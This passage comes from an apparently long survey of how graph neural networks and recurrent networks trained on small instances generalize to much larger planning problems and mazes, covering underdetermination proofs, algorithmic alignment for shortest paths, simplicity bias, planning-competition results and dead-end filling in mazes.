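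They prove that unfamiliar patterns leave room for bad solutions. Suppose a network with *d* layers can solve a task on graphs of every size, and every large test graph has at least one node whose *d*-pattern is absent from the training graphs. Then there is a network with at most three more layers that solves the task perfectly on the training graphs and has an arbitrarily large error on every one of the test graphs. (The theorem assumes a finite number of possible training and test graphs.)

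The proof builds such a network. A *d*-layer network must give the same output to any two nodes with the same *d*-pattern, but a network with two more layers can assign any chosen output to each *d*-pattern on a finite list. The constructed network gives the right outputs for familiar patterns, and it also computes an extra number that is 0 for those patterns and 1 for unfamiliar ones. A final layer multiplies this number by a huge constant. In training the extra number is always 0, so the error is zero and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

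This only proves that bad solutions exist, and training might still avoid them. To test whether it does, the researchers took a "teacher" network with fixed random weights and trained "student" networks of the same type to reproduce its outputs. This ensured that a solution for every size existed. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, and each pair of nodes was joined with probability 0.3. The students' error on new graphs of this size was effectively zero. When the probability stayed at 0.3, the error grew as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes, and in a further experiment to 500. It grew far less when the researchers lowered the probability to keep the average degree constant. On 100-node graphs, the error was lowest at a probability of 0.15, where the average degree is close to that of the training graphs.

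Three-layer networks trained to count edges showed the same pattern. On 100-node graphs, their average error score was 1.8 million at a probability of 0.3 and 5.1 at 0.15, though results varied widely between runs. Including one labelled 100-node graph in training reduced the score at 0.3 from about 1.9 million to 679. The wrong rule is known only in the one-layer case. The three-layer networks trained only on small graphs had clearly not learned to count edges, but their error scores don't show what they computed instead, so these failures could be either rule misgeneralization or plain breakdown.

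On the task of finding the size of the largest fully connected group of nodes, increasing the network's depth from one layer to three raised the loss on larger, denser graphs from 402 to 2,325. Where the local patterns stayed similar, the same change raised the loss only from 96 to 119. The theory predicts this, because each extra layer makes the network distinguish more local patterns, and more of these will be new in a large graph.

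The evidence from real data is less clear. The researchers trained networks on the smaller half of the graphs in each of seven collections of molecules and social networks, then tested them on the largest tenth. Accuracy fell in five of the seven, by 7.3 to 15.5 percentage points, but the size of the drop did not closely match the change in local patterns. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points in a collection of film collaborations, where the 2-patterns of small and large graphs hardly overlapped, and by 9.6 points in a collection of molecules called NCI1, where they overlapped heavily. The class balance in NCI1 also changed, with one of the two classes making up 62% of the small graphs but 19% of the largest. A shift in local patterns is therefore only one possible cause of the drops.

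### Networks built like the algorithm

Since the training data don't determine the rule, designers can try to build a network in which the right rule is the easy one to learn. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain when this works in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. They begin with the feedforward networks that a graph network uses to combine the numbers at neighbouring nodes. The output of such a feedforward network soon becomes a straight line in every direction away from the origin outside the range of its training data, at least with the common ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Xu and colleagues proved this for very wide two-layer networks under an idealized form of training, and observed it in other networks. A network trained on the curve *x*² for small *x* will match the curve there and continue as a straight line beyond it.

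A feedforward network can therefore extrapolate a sum, but not a square or a minimum. A graph network can still extrapolate a task that involves a minimum if its designers build the minimum into it. Shortest paths are the standard example. The Bellman–Ford algorithm gives each node *u* a distance from a source node and updates it in steps:

$$d_k(u)=\min_{v}\big[d_{k-1}(v)+w(v,u)\big]$$

Here *v* ranges over *u* and its neighbours, and *w*(*v*, *u*) is the length of the edge between them, or zero if *v* is *u*. Suppose the source has an edge of length 2 to node A and an edge of length 7 to node B, and an edge of length 3 joins A and B. After one step, A has distance 2 and B has distance 7. After two steps, B has distance 5, the length of the route through A. After *k* steps, each node's distance is the length of the shortest route from the source that uses at most *k* edges.

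If each layer of a graph network takes the minimum over incoming messages, the feedforward parts only have to learn addition. Researchers call this kind of match between the structures of a network and an algorithm "algorithmic alignment". If each layer takes a sum instead, as many graph networks do, the feedforward parts have to imitate a minimum, which they can do within the range of the training data but not beyond it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, building in the minimum mattered much more outside the training range than inside it, so a designer who compared the two networks only on small instances could easily miss the difference.

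A network whose structure suits the task still needs suitable training data. Xu and colleagues state their general claim about alignment as a hypothesis and prove it for one simple task, finding the largest degree in a graph. The proof fails if the training graphs all have the same largest degree or the same smallest degree, as cycles do. In experiments on shortest paths, errors were higher when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense. The designers must also know in advance that the task calls for a minimum, so they supply part of the rule themselves.

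### Learning shortest paths from a few small graphs

Nerem and colleagues turned this idea into a guarantee for graphs of any size. The simplest version concerns a one-layer network with five weights that has to perform one Bellman–Ford step. Its training set is eight graphs, each a path with one or two edges. If the network's error is below ε/20 at every node of these eight graphs, then on any graph its output *h* satisfies

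$$(1-\varepsilon)\,x-\varepsilon\;\le\; h\;\le\;(1+\varepsilon)\,x+\varepsilon$$

where *x* is the correct value. The theorem holds because a network with so few weights has few ways to behave, and the eight graphs test all of them.

Larger networks can learn more wrong rules because they have many more weights, so for these networks the main theorem adds a penalty to the training loss for every nonzero weight. Nerem and colleagues calculated the smallest number of nonzero weights that can perform *K* steps of Bellman–Ford. They then chose a small set of training graphs on which no network with fewer nonzero weights can be accurate. A network whose total loss is close enough to the minimum must use exactly that number of weights, and the edge lengths in the training graphs fix their values. Such a network approximates *K* steps of the algorithm on every graph.

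This does not contradict the underdetermination argument. A network could still have a cutoff at *N* nodes, but the cutoff would need extra weights, and the penalty makes it too expensive. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Each layer takes a minimum over its incoming messages.
- The training set contains the specially chosen graphs.
- Training comes close to the lowest possible loss, including the penalty.
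- Edge lengths are not negative, and they add up to less than a number fixed in advance.
- The task is to find distances along routes of at most *K* edges.

The proof does not show that gradient descent reaches such a low loss, so Nerem and colleagues tested this with a two-layer network. The exact penalty is based on the number of nonzero weights, which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. They penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. The final test error was 0.006 with this penalty and 0.288 without it. On sparse graphs with 1,000 nodes, the relative error was 0.0035 with the penalty and 0.0183 without it, so the design alone gave fairly good results there.

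The limit to *K* edges matters for planning because larger maps have longer routes. One solution is to feed the network's output back into it. Running the two-step network three times gives six steps. On the 1,000-node graphs, this left the penalized network's error almost unchanged, at 0.0041, but raised the other network's error to 0.0951. A network can therefore look adequate at the length it was trained for but have small flaws that build up with repetition.

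Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, extended such guarantees to other algorithms. Their argument needs a measure of distance between graphs, and a finite list of training graphs such that every possible graph, of any size, lies within a distance *r* of one on the list. It also needs a limit *L* on how much the network's output, or the correct answer, can change per unit of distance. For any graph *x* and a nearby training graph *x*ᵢ, the network *f* and the correct answer *f*\* then satisfy

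$$|f(x)-f^*(x)|\le |f(x)-f(x_i)|+|f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)|+|f^*(x_i)-f^*(x)|\le 2Lr+\text{training error}$$

A finite set of training graphs can cover infinitely many graphs if the network's layers take averages, minimums or maximums, because a huge graph may then look much like a small one. This applies to shortest paths, a fixed number of steps of PageRank (which ranks web pages by their links) and some packing problems. For *K* steps of Bellman–Ford, Wittig and colleagues need only *K* + 1 training graphs, all of them paths, and a penalty that gradient descent can use. But the edge lengths and the strength of the penalty grow exponentially with *K*.

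The argument does not cover networks that take plain sums and have to count. In a graph where all *n* nodes are joined to each other, every node has degree *n* − 1. If the degree can change only slowly with distance, these graphs get further and further apart as *n* grows, and no finite list covers them. The guarantee therefore does not cover edge counting. However, the one-layer network learned to count edges from only two graphs with different ratios of nodes to edges, so a task outside the guarantee may still be learnable.

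Wittig and colleagues also prove impossibility results, including that a standard graph network cannot compute shortest distances from a source unless the input marks the source node. In their tests on graphs with 64 to 1,024 nodes, the error stayed near 0.003 with the mark and was above 0.8 without it. More training would not help without the mark, because the failure comes from a limit on what the network can represent, not from learning the wrong rule. Like Nerem and colleagues, they do not prove that gradient descent finds the solutions their theorems describe. Their results also cover only single computations that a planner may need, such as the distance to the nearest package, not complete policies.

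### Is the simplest rule the intended one?

A common reply to the underdetermination argument is that networks prefer simple rules, and a rule that works at every size is simpler than one with a cutoff. The first claim has some support. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes evidence that a network with random weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one, with the probability falling roughly exponentially as the function's shortest description gets longer. It also describes work in which choosing the random networks differently weakened this preference and harmed generalization. The preference therefore depends on the learning setup.

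Even a learner that always chooses the simplest rule that fits can learn the wrong one if its training examples are too short. A 1967 result by E. Mark Gold implied that such a learner finds the right rule once the examples are long enough, but didn't indicate how long that is. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) shows that the required length depends on the type of rule. For finite automata, machines that read a string of symbols and have a fixed number of states, the learner needs all strings up to length 2*c* − 2 when the right rule has *c* states. For context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets, no program can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the grammar. The paper also proves bounds for some programs related to transformers.

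The automaton result lets us check the simplicity argument on an example. Suppose an automaton reads one symbol for each package in a van, "heavy" or "light", and accepts or rejects the load. The rule "accept every load" takes one state. The rule "accept at most three packages" takes five, one for each count from zero to three and one for anything larger. If no training load has more than three packages, both rules fit, and the learner chooses the simpler one, "accept every load". That rule is correct if the van can hold any load, but wrong if it holds only three packages. In the second case, the learner may need to see correctly labelled loads of up to 2 × 5 − 2 = 8 packages before it is certain to find the right rule. The designers can know that eight is enough only if they already know how many states the right rule needs.

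So a preference for simpler rules would make a network less likely to learn the parking policy, but more likely to ignore a real limit of three packages. Exceptions and safety constraints generally make a rule longer. If they never affect the solutions to small instances, a preference for short rules favours leaving them out.

Which rule is simplest also depends on the measure of simplicity. In the edge-counting example, the right rule has the smallest sum of absolute weights, 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the rule that only counts nodes. But the mixed rule, which outputs 395 for a graph with 450 edges, has the smallest sum of squared weights. Two common penalties meant to keep a network simple therefore favour different rules on the same data. Even the sum of absolute weights favours a wrong rule if the training graphs have fewer than half as many edges as nodes.

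Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat simplicity as something a learner trades against accuracy. In their model, the learner chooses the rule *p* with the lowest total cost in bits:

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

*L*(*p*) is the length of the rule's description, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose a crude rule takes 20 bits to describe and needs 0.1 extra bits per example, while a better rule takes 120 bits and needs no extra bits. The learner selects the crude rule up to 1,000 examples and the better one after that. The description length depends on the learner, because relevant built-in knowledge can make some rules shorter to describe.

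They tested the model on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as below or above five. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and small watermarks were a more complex one. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched clues in the order the model predicted. The networks first relied less on colour and more on the digit's shape, but with enough data they could come to rely on the watermarks, which may fail in new conditions.

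These experiments used images and involved no change in size, but the same formula can be applied to planners. If a wrong rule fits every small instance perfectly, then *D*(*p*) is zero for both the wrong rule and the right one, and the learner chooses between them by description length alone, whatever the value of *N*. If the wrong rule is shorter for that learner, more small instances will not help, because only instances on which the two rules disagree can change the choice.

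Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more basic objection to arguments from simplicity. Classical learning theory has theorems that connect simplicity with good generalization, but they concern the simplicity of the whole class of models a learner can choose from. A small class is less likely to contain a model that fits the training data by luck. Recent explanations of deep learning refer instead to the simplicity of the individual model that training finds, and no theorem connects that property to generalization. The shortest-path guarantees avoid this objection because they rest on a specific measure of simplicity, which for Nerem and colleagues is the number of nonzero weights, and on a proof that the intended algorithm is simplest by that measure on the chosen training graphs.

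## How well do graph-network policies work on much larger planning problems?

Researchers test whether a graph-network policy works across a whole planning domain by training it on small instances and counting how many larger ones it solves. In Blocksworld, the best policies solve instances with more than 16 times as many blocks as any in training. In some other domains, they fail on most of the large instances, and the number solved is rarely enough to show why.

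### From facts to action scores

A relational graph neural network treats a planning state as a set of objects joined by facts. In Blocksworld, for example, the objects might be blocks *a*, *b* and *c*, and the facts might be that *c* is on *b*, *b* is on *a*, and *a* is on the table. In the version used in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025), the network stores a list of 32 numbers for each object. Its input contains the current facts and the goal facts, which are marked separately. It also contains an extra object for each available action, linked to the objects that the action involves. The one for lifting *c* off *b*, for example, is linked to *c* and *b*.

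Each layer of the network then does three things:

1. For every fact, a small feedforward network reads the lists of the objects in that fact and produces a message for each of them. All "on" facts share the same weights, but the upper block and the lower block get different messages.
2. Each object combines its incoming messages into one by taking the largest value of each number.
3. Another feedforward network, shared by all objects, uses the combined message to update the object's list.

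After the last layer, the network computes a score for each action *a* in state *s*:

$$Q(s,a)=F\Big(x(o_a),\;\sum_{o}x(o)\Big)$$

Here *x*(*o*ₐ) is the final list for the action's own object, the sum runs over the ordinary objects, and *F* is a feedforward network. The score is the negative of the estimated number of steps left after choosing *a*, so the greedy policy takes the action with the highest score.

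A graph network's weights are not tied to particular objects, so the same network can run on 3 blocks or 488. But information moves only one block up or down a tower per layer, so in a 30-layer network, information about the 31st block above *x* cannot reach *x*. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, point out that a policy may therefore fail even to clear a block when there are many more blocks above it than layers in the network.

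The way objects combine messages also matters. The maximum of ten identical messages is the same as the maximum of three, but their sum is more than three times as large. The 2022 network used a smooth approximation of the maximum, which for *n* equal messages exceeds the true maximum by ln(*n*)/8. This excess grows slowly, from 0.14 for three messages to 0.77 for 488. The sum over all objects in the final score grows much faster, so *F* has to extrapolate from the sums in its training data.

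### A rule these networks cannot represent

Message-passing networks cannot express some rules, whatever the size of the problem. They can distinguish two structures only if the one-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman (1-WL) test also can. The test starts by giving all objects of the same type the same colour, then repeatedly recolours each object according to its own colour and those of its neighbours. Two-variable counting logic, or C₂, has the same limit. Its formulas use only two variables but can count, as in "at least three blocks rest on the table".

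An example from Logistics shows what this excludes. Two cities each have an airport and a depot, and at each airport there is an airplane and a truck carrying one package. In state A, each package is bound for the depot in its own city, and in state B, for the depot in the other city. The facts link each package to its truck, the truck to the airport, the airport to its city, the city to its depot, and the depot to the package bound for it. These links form two separate rings of five objects in A and a single ring of ten in B.

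Every object has the same surroundings in both states. Each depot, for example, lies in one city and is the destination of one package. The test therefore never distinguishes A from B, and a network that starts all objects with the same numbers gives "drive the truck to the depot" the same score in both. That move is the right first step in A but a detour in B, where the truck should unload at the airport. A formula that expresses the difference has to relate a package, a location and a city at once, which takes three variables. More training cannot help, but designers can add a fact to the input that records whether a package is already in its destination city.

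### Explaining each failure

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner first tested this limit in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (2021). As the theory predicts, their networks learned optimal general policies where two-variable features suffice, but not where three variables are necessary. In 2022 they aimed to learn policies that solve close to 100% of the larger instances and, where a policy fell short, to explain the failure logically and fix it if possible.

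Researchers trained a graph-network policy on Blocksworld instances with four to seven blocks and tested it on instances with nine to 17. When they barred the agent from revisiting states, it solved every test instance in five of eight domains. It solved 60% in Logistics and 73% in both Reward, where an agent collects rewards on a grid, and a version of Spanner without dead ends. They attributed the Logistics failures to the two-variable limit on what the network can express, and the Reward and Spanner failures to distances longer than its 30 layers could cover.

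The repairs mostly support these explanations. Adding facts about which city a package is in raised Logistics coverage from 60% to 100%. But when the agent was allowed to revisit states, it still solved only 14%, so being able to represent which city a package is in did not stop it from cycling through the same states. In Spanner, the researchers added facts about which locations lie further along the corridor, so that distance no longer depended on the number of layers. A five-layer network then solved 86% of the test instances, and a two-layer network solved all of them. The five-layer network had enough expressive power, and the researchers suspect that it overfit. This fits the earlier finding that deeper networks respond to more local patterns, including ones that are new in large instances.

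The training objective could also make a policy fail. One version required the estimated distance to the goal to fall by exactly one with each best move, as the true shortest distance does, while another required it to fall by at least one. In Blocksworld, where no efficient policy always finds the shortest plan, coverage was 0% with the exact requirement and 100% with the looser one.

In their later policy-gradient experiments, Ståhlberg and colleagues trained policies on instances of the original Spanner domain with at most four nuts and six spanners, and the policies failed when there were more. The agent in this domain cannot walk back for a spanner it has missed. The researchers found "no logical reason" for the failure. A two-variable feature can recognize the dead ends that missed spanners create, so the network could have represented the right rule. Coverage rose to 100% when they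 calculated the policy's values exactly in a table instead of estimating them with a network, and they concluded that training had sampled too few dead ends. These failures could come from a policy that stops collecting after six spanners or from one that chooses erratically among many, and coverage does not distinguish the two.

### Learning from failed runs and from search

These early methods needed instances small enough to list every state. On larger ones, an agent acting at random almost never reaches the goal and so has nothing to learn from. Ståhlberg and Geffner addressed this with Lifted HER, a method based on hindsight experience replay that treats a failed run as a successful run for an easier goal. If the goal is a tower of four particular blocks and the agent stacks two other blocks, training stores the run as a success for the goal of stacking those two. As the agent improves,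 these substitute goals grow. After training on instances with two to 14 blocks, the best network solved all 100 test instances with 20 to 50 blocks.

Relabelling can also hide mistakes. In Childsnack, an agent that gives gluten-free sandwiches to children who don't need them may have none left for those who do. Because it has still fed some children, the method stores the run as a success for a smaller goal. Ståhlberg and Geffner note that training then contains no examples of how to avoid such dead ends for the original goal. This teaches the policy the wrong behavior even on the smallest instances.

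Aichmüller and colleagues kept a similar network but replaced trial and error with search. Their training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a training instance, most often one for which the program has found a plan but still explores useless states.
2. Search for a plan for up to 60 seconds. The search ranks each unexplored action by the steps already taken plus twice the network's estimate of the steps remaining.
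3. Store the explored actions and what the search learned about them.
4. Adjust the network's scores to fit the stored results.

For most actions, the target in step 4 is one step plus the best estimate in the next state. If the search has found a plan that reaches the goal in ten steps, counting from the start of the action, the target is at most ten steps, even if the network's estimate is 14. Actions that leave the agent with no available actions get a fixed penalty. Better scores make the next search more efficient, which lets the program solve harder training instances.

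They tested the networks on ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 90 test instances each. In Blocksworld, the largest instance grows from 29 blocks in training to 488 in testing. The largest instance grows from 21 objects to 681 in Miconic (an elevator domain) and from 28 to 596 in Rovers. The 29-block maximum includes validation instances, which are used to choose among saved networks. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) lists at most 20 blocks for training and 21 to 29 for validation on the same benchmark.

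The table gives coverage in percent. LAMA is a conventional planner that searches each instance without training. The AlphaZero column shows results for a network of the same design that learned from the kind of search used in the game-playing program AlphaZero.

| Domain | Greedy policy | Same network guiding a search | Lifted HER | LAMA | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100 | 79 | 98 | 61 | 31 |
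| Miconic | 100 | 98 | 90 | 100 | 28 |
| Spanner | 100 | 27 | 97 | 33 | 73 |
| Ferry | 87 | 77 | 100 | 78 | 19 |
| Transport | 73 | 57 | 96 | 77 | 0 |
| Satellite | 61 | 33 | 56 | 100 | 0 |
| Childsnack | 41 | 29 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Rovers | 24 | 11 | 32 | 79 | 0 |
| Floortile | 20 | 28 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Sokoban | 14 | 32 | 8 | 44 | 0 |

Averaged over the ten domains, the greedy policy, Lifted HER and LAMA each solve about 62% of instances. The learned policies lead in Blocksworld and Spanner, where a simple general policy exists, while LAMA leads in Satellite and Rovers. The AlphaZero runs often failed on validation instances only slightly larger than the training ones, so their low scores are weak evidence about the effect of the large size shift. Aichmüller and colleagues do not rule out better results with more computation.

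For each domain, the greedy column shows whichever of five training runs did best on the validation instances. Across all five, Blocksworld coverage averaged 83%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. In Transport the average was 85%, higher than the chosen run's 73%. The runs in each domain differed only in their random seeds, yet their policies behave differently on large instances, and choosing a run by its results on slightly larger validation instances did not reliably find the best one. This is expected if the small instances do not determine which rule a policy learns.

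In Spanner, training aims for the shortest plans, in which the agent picks up only the spanners it needs, but an agent that picks up every spanner it meets will also succeed on problems of any size. Aichmüller and colleagues suspect that their policy picks up every spanner, and that further training towards optimal plans may remove this habit. If they are right, a rule that produces longer plans than necessary on small instances generalizes better than the rule that training aims for.

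### Good rankings, poor distances

In seven of the ten domains, using the trained network to guide a search lowered coverage by more than two percentage points compared with taking the highest-scoring action. The drop was largest in Spanner, from 100% to 27%. This is surprising at first because a search, unlike a greedy policy, can recover from a bad choice.

Aichmüller and colleagues' main explanation is that on larger instances the network still ranks the actions within a state correctly, but its distance estimates become unreliable. A search needs these estimates because it compares states from different parts of the instance. Suppose one state is 40 steps from the start and 60 from the goal, and another is five steps from the start and 100 from the goal. With correct estimates, their search priorities are 40 + 2 × 60 = 160 and 5 + 2 × 100 = 205, and the search continues from the more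 advanced state because its value is lower. If the network, trained only on short plans, instead estimates 45 and 50 steps remaining, the priorities become 130 and 105, and the search returns to the state near the start. The greedy policy doesn't compare these states, so in the advanced state it only has to score the right action slightly above the others.

The network's design makes this plausible. It processes all the actions in a state together, so it can compare them directly, but nothing makes its scores consistent between states. Those actions also share one summary of the whole state, so if that summary drifts on large instances, it may shift all their scores in a similar way.

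They also offer a second explanation, that large instances have too many actions. The hardest Childsnack instance has 46,703,541 available actions in its starting state. Each search stopped after exploring 10,000 actions or after one hour, and failed searches more often ran out of time, which fits this explanation. On Blocksworld instances that a standard search method could also solve, the guided search explored 29 actions on average for plans of 29 steps, so it wasted no exploration. On the Spanner instances that both methods solved, it explored an average of 981 actions for plans of only 14 steps. The number of available actions can hardly account for so much wasted exploration on such short plans, so poor estimates are the more likely explanation in Spanner.

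Both causes could contribute, in different proportions in each domain. Comparing the estimates with true distances on instances of increasing size would separate them, whereas coverage and exploration counts combine them. If the rankings do stay accurate at sizes where the estimates fail, then what carries over to large instances is closer to a rule for choosing actions than to a prediction of outcomes. Under Ngo and colleagues' definition, this would be evidence against the network representing a goal.

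### A wrong rule that looks like random behaviour

Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies: On Learning Efficient and Robust Q-Value Functions*, show how a consistent error inside a network can produce aimless behaviour. They wanted networks that score all actions in one pass, because the usual method of evaluating every possible next state took four to 18 times as long. The training data came from an optimal planner. If the planner is six steps from the goal when it takes an action, the network learns that this action has a value of six steps. It learns nothing about the other actions, so answering "six" for every action fits the data perfectly but gives the network no basis for choosing between them.

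The networks learned something close to this. In the relational version, the average error for the planner's actions was 0.54 steps, but the other actions' scores differed from the scores of the planner's actions by only 0.71 on average, so the policy often chose nearly at random. In Blocksworld, coverage fell below 30% at five blocks, while a network that evaluated each next state reached 52.

Müller and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty whenever the estimate for another action is less than one step above the estimate for the planner's action. In the example, the estimates for the other actions must be at least seven to avoid the penalty. With this change alone, the largest size at which the test stopped rose from 5 to 54 in Blocksworld, from 36 to 100 in Rovers and from 50 to 100 in Logistics. The maximum size in the test was 100.

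The unpenalized policy's network estimates fairly accurately how far the state is from the goal but largely ignores the action, so it computes the wrong function. A researcher watching the policy would see it wander and call this a capability failure. The size of the training instances is not the cause, because larger ones with the same kind of labels would allow the same mistake.

The corrected policy's limit of 54 blocks may reflect the test's step limit more than the policy's ability. Each run could take at most 100 steps plus one per object, or 154 steps for 54 blocks. A policy that moves every block to the table and then builds the towers can need four actions per block, or 216 in total, so it can fail the test even if it is correct. On the competition instances, which had a time limit instead of a step limit, the corrected policy solved 79% of the Blocksworld problems with plans averaging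 233 steps.

### Telling the failures apart

Rovers and Satellite are the clearest candidates for domains whose rules the network cannot represent, because those rules need more than two variables. The 2026 lookahead experiments partly tested this. Before each decision, a short search explores from the current state and keeps a new state only if it makes some fact true for the first time in that search. The policy then picks one of the kept states and jumps to it. In Delivery, whatever the map size, each package takes two jumps, one to pick it up and one to deliver it. The search handles the steps in between, so the network no longer has to measure long distances or make every distinction along the way.

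To make this practical on huge instances, Aichmüller and colleagues used a coarser test of novelty, which keeps fewer states. They also gave the network all the kept states at once, describing each by the facts it adds or removes. The resulting policies solved 668 of the 900 competition instances, compared with 519 for a policy that chooses single actions and 586 for LAMA. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers ran five saved networks on the test instances and reported the best result.

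In Rovers, the single-action policy solved 27 of 90 instances. The new state description alone raised this to 43, lookahead with an older description solved 24, and lookahead with the new description solved 67. In Satellite, the combination raised the number solved from 51 to 88. These gains would be expected if the old networks could not represent the necessary distinctions. But the penalty that Müller and colleagues added also produced large gains in Rovers, Satellite and Logistics, without changing what the network can represent. So some failures in these domains come from what the network learned. Random instances seldom have the exact symmetry of the two-city example, and a network may solve most of them without having a rule that works for all of them.

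The lookahead policy solved all 60 easy and medium Childsnack instances but only four of the 30 hard ones. The hard results are almost no evidence of whether it learned the right rule, because even a policy with a perfect rule could run out of time. On the hardest instances, just listing the available actions takes up to ten minutes.

The complexity results above imply that a general policy for Sokoban that runs in polynomial time almost certainly does not exist. The lookahead policy solved none of the medium or hard levels. Size is only part of the problem, because Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner's greedy policy solved just 681 of 1,000 new levels that were the same size as in training (10×10 with four boxes). A search guided by the same network solved all 1,000 after exploring 207 actions on average. The network's guidance is therefore useful but unreliable, even without a size shift. The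 policy might consistently miss one way of trapping a box, which would be a wrong rule, or it might make scattered errors.

The lookahead policy's failure on Floortile, in which robots must paint a pattern without blocking their own way, seems to come from training, since the policy did not solve even the easy instances. The researchers attribute this to relabelling, which rarely turns a failed Floortile run into a useful example. Müller and colleagues instead trained a relational network on optimal plans, and it solved 37% of the competition's Floortile instances.

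Delivery is a rare case in which researchers describe what a failing policy does. Lifted HER solved only 12 of 100 test instances with six to ten packages, and Ståhlberg and Geffner report that the networks typically learn to deliver just one package. This resembles the parking policy, but it is probably not rule misgeneralization, because the rule "deliver one" probably also failed on many training instances. Those had up to five packages, and random exploration almost never delivered two in one run. The search-based training of Aichmüller and colleagues reached 93% on the same test, although they used some test instances to choose among saved networks, so the network could evidently represent and learn the complete rule. Ståhlberg and Geffner do not say whether their agent parks or wanders after its first delivery.

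## What have recurrent networks learned from small mazes and puzzles?

A recurrent network can repeat its block of computation more times on a larger problem, so it avoids the distance limit of a graph network with a fixed number of layers. Researchers have trained recurrent networks on 9×9 mazes and used them to solve mazes as large as 801×801. They have also identified the rule that one of these networks, DT-Net, appears to follow. The rule works on loop-free mazes of any size but fails on every maze that contains a loop.

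### Networks that run for longer

In these experiments, the network receives an image of a maze with the start and finish marked, and it has to output an image that highlights the path between them. It has three parts:

$$f(x;m)=h\big(r^m(p(x))\big)$$

The first part, *p*, converts the maze *x* into a feature map, a grid with many numbers at each position. The block *r* updates this map *m* times, and *h* converts the result into a path. Each part applies its small filters identically at every position, so the network accepts mazes of any size. Each layer combines information only from nearby positions, so information takes more repetitions of *r* to cross a larger maze.

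In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 and tested them on 13×13 mazes. The networks solved about half of the larger mazes with the 20 repetitions used in training, and over 70% with five more. Ordinary networks, whose layers each have their own weights, did worse at similar depths and cannot run for longer. In another task, the network had to determine whether the number of ones up to each position in a string of bits was odd or even. Its answers settled from the start of the string to the end, as they would in a simple hand-written program. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned processes that extend to harder problems.

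Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) found in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* that these early networks lose a correct answer if they run for too long, which they call overthinking. Their design feeds the original maze into the block at every repetition, so information about the maze is not lost. They also changed the training so that the network first runs for a random number of repetitions, then has to reach the solution within a further random number. A rule such as "do this on the fifth repetition" fails under this training, which pushes the network towards a step that improves any partial solution.

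With both changes, the networks solved 97% of 59×59 mazes on average. Without the new training method they solved 83%, and without access to the original maze they failed completely. The networks with both changes also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and in 20 of the other 26 they got only one pixel out of 166,464 wrong. Bansal and colleagues then interfered with the network while it was running. When they erased the feature map after 50 repetitions, the network solved the maze again. When they swapped in the feature map from a different maze, the network returned to the solution of the maze it was originally given. They described the network as having synthesized "a scalable algorithm".

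Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, proposed that path independence explains when extra repetitions help. A network is path independent if its long-run behaviour depends on the input but not on the state in which the computation starts. For example, repeatedly replacing *z* with (*z* + 1)/2 approaches 1 from any starting number, whereas repeatedly adding 1 gives a result that depends on the starting number and on when one stops. Anil and colleagues found that networks closer to path independence did better on harder instances. They also tested the connection by changing how they trained networks on the bit-string task. Starting from random states made the networks more path independent and more accurate on longer strings, while a penalty on path independence made them less accurate. Their maze network, now known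 as PI-Net, uses a numerical solver to look for a state that the block leaves unchanged.

Networks with the same design and training data can differ greatly in how well they solve larger mazes. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) trained networks with Bansal and colleagues' design on 9×9 mazes, using standard training. All the runs solved 99.9% of 13×13 mazes, but at 31×31 one run solved nearly every maze and another stalled at about 48%. Testing only at 13×13 would not have revealed this difference. In the same experiments, Bansal and colleagues' training method averaged 75% at 31×31, whereas they had reported 97% on even larger 59×59 mazes, so their result seems sensitive to details of the setup.

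Tran and colleagues raised accuracy at 31×31 to 99.9% by adding a second network that scores proposed paths. This network learns to give higher scores to slightly blurred copies of the correct path, and the maze network learns to produce paths that score highly. A much simpler change, which only made the training targets less extreme, reached 98.2%. Neither result shows which rule the networks learned, because these tests changed only the size of the maze.

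Longer runs don't help with every puzzle. Tran and colleagues also trained a different recurrent network on Sudoku puzzles with 20% of the squares hidden. When they hid 50%, which leaves the board the same size but makes the solution longer, the network solved 32.3% of the puzzles. Doubling the computation raised this only to 32.6%. They suggest that such networks lack an explicit way to check partial solutions and backtrack.

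### Dead-end filling

Filling in dead ends until none are left solves any maze without loops. *Understanding Mesa Optimization Using Toy Models*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a maze network that seems to follow this rule. In each round, it discards every cell that has only one remaining neighbour, except the start and the finish.

In the two mazes below, the start is A and the finish is I. They differ only in the opening between E and F.

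```
Without a loop        With a loop

A---B---C             A---B---C
    |   |                 |   |
D   E   F             D   E---F
|   |                 |   |
G---H---I             G---H---I
```

| Round | Cells filled without a loop | Cells filled with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, F | D |
| 2 | C, G | G |
| 3 | none | none |
| Cells left at the end | A, B, E, H, I | A, B, C, E, F, H, I |

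In the first maze, the remaining cells are exactly the path from A to I. In the second, the shortest path is the same, but C and F also remain because the loop B–C–F–E has no dead end where the rule could start.

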